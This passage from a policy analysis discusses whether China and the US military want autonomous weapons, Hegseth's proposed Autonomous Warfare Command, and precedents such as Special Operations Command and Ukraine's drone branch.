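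But party control is also a reason to keep decisions in human hands. A weapon that picks its own targets makes choices that no party official has approved, and a mistake near Taiwan could start a war at a time the leadership did not choose. Political officers cannot watch a neural network for signs of disloyalty as they would a colonel. Commanders who fear punishment for their own errors may also be reluctant to take responsibility for a machine's errors. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi gave up little by agreeing, but the statement is consistent with a leadership that wants to make the gravest decisions itself.

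Both lines of reasoning are speculative, and they may apply to different weapons. The party could let drones hunt for vehicles during a war and still refuse to let any machine start one. When Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that competitors use autonomous technology with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", he cited no evidence. American officials may be right about China, but judging from what is public, they are mostly guessing.

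### Why create a separate command?

Hegseth's reasons for Autonomous Warfare Command suggest that he thinks the American military services do not want autonomy enough, so the command is not proof that they want it. Civilian leaders can supply direction and urgency, he said, but "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. He would have less need of a new structure if he trusted the services to keep buying drones after he left. He also wants each service to create specialties in autonomy, so that "a new generation of autonomous warfighters" will have careers to follow. In Rosen's theory, this is the remedy when a service's existing career paths work against an innovation.

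Hegseth has also treated internal approvals as an obstacle. Two days before he announced the command, he signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers are to finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

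The US services would say they are willing to adopt autonomous weapons. The Air Force and the Navy were developing uncrewed aircraft to fly with their fighters before Hegseth announced anything. The Army is setting up its own command for uncrewed systems, and US Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America, recently formed a branch for autonomous warfare. Some of this may be an effort to keep a newcomer from controlling drones, but competing for a weapon still shows a willingness to have it.

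The United States has created a command for a neglected kind of force before. Congress established Special Operations Command in 1987 over the objections of Pentagon leaders, after a failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran exposed how poorly the services supported such units. It gave the command its own budget and the power to buy equipment, much like the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants. The command's creation showed that the services had not made special operations a priority, and the command went on to produce generations of officers who did. A command for drones could change the armed forces' preferences in the same way, whatever they prefer now.

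A country may create a separate organisation for uncrewed systems even when its existing forces want them. Ukraine made them a separate branch of its forces in 2024, when front-line units were already demanding drones and the problem was how to train crews and share what they learned. Some American officials similarly describe their own problem as one of scattered efforts. The Pentagon's slow deliveries under Replicator make Hegseth's doubts about the services more credible, though Steckler's evidence suggests that procedure and weak manufacturing caused much of the delay.

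The new command shows that civilian leaders and some senators doubt that the services will buy cheap drones in large numbers on their own. It shows very little about whether officers want those drones to choose their own targets. Admiral Bradley, who insists on a human in the loop, leads Special Operations Command, the closest precedent for the new one. The first commander of Autonomous Warfare Command could be eager for drones and still insist, as Bradley does, that a human approve each attack. The list of weapons the commander submits for review under the Directive would settle the question if the Pentagon disclosed it.
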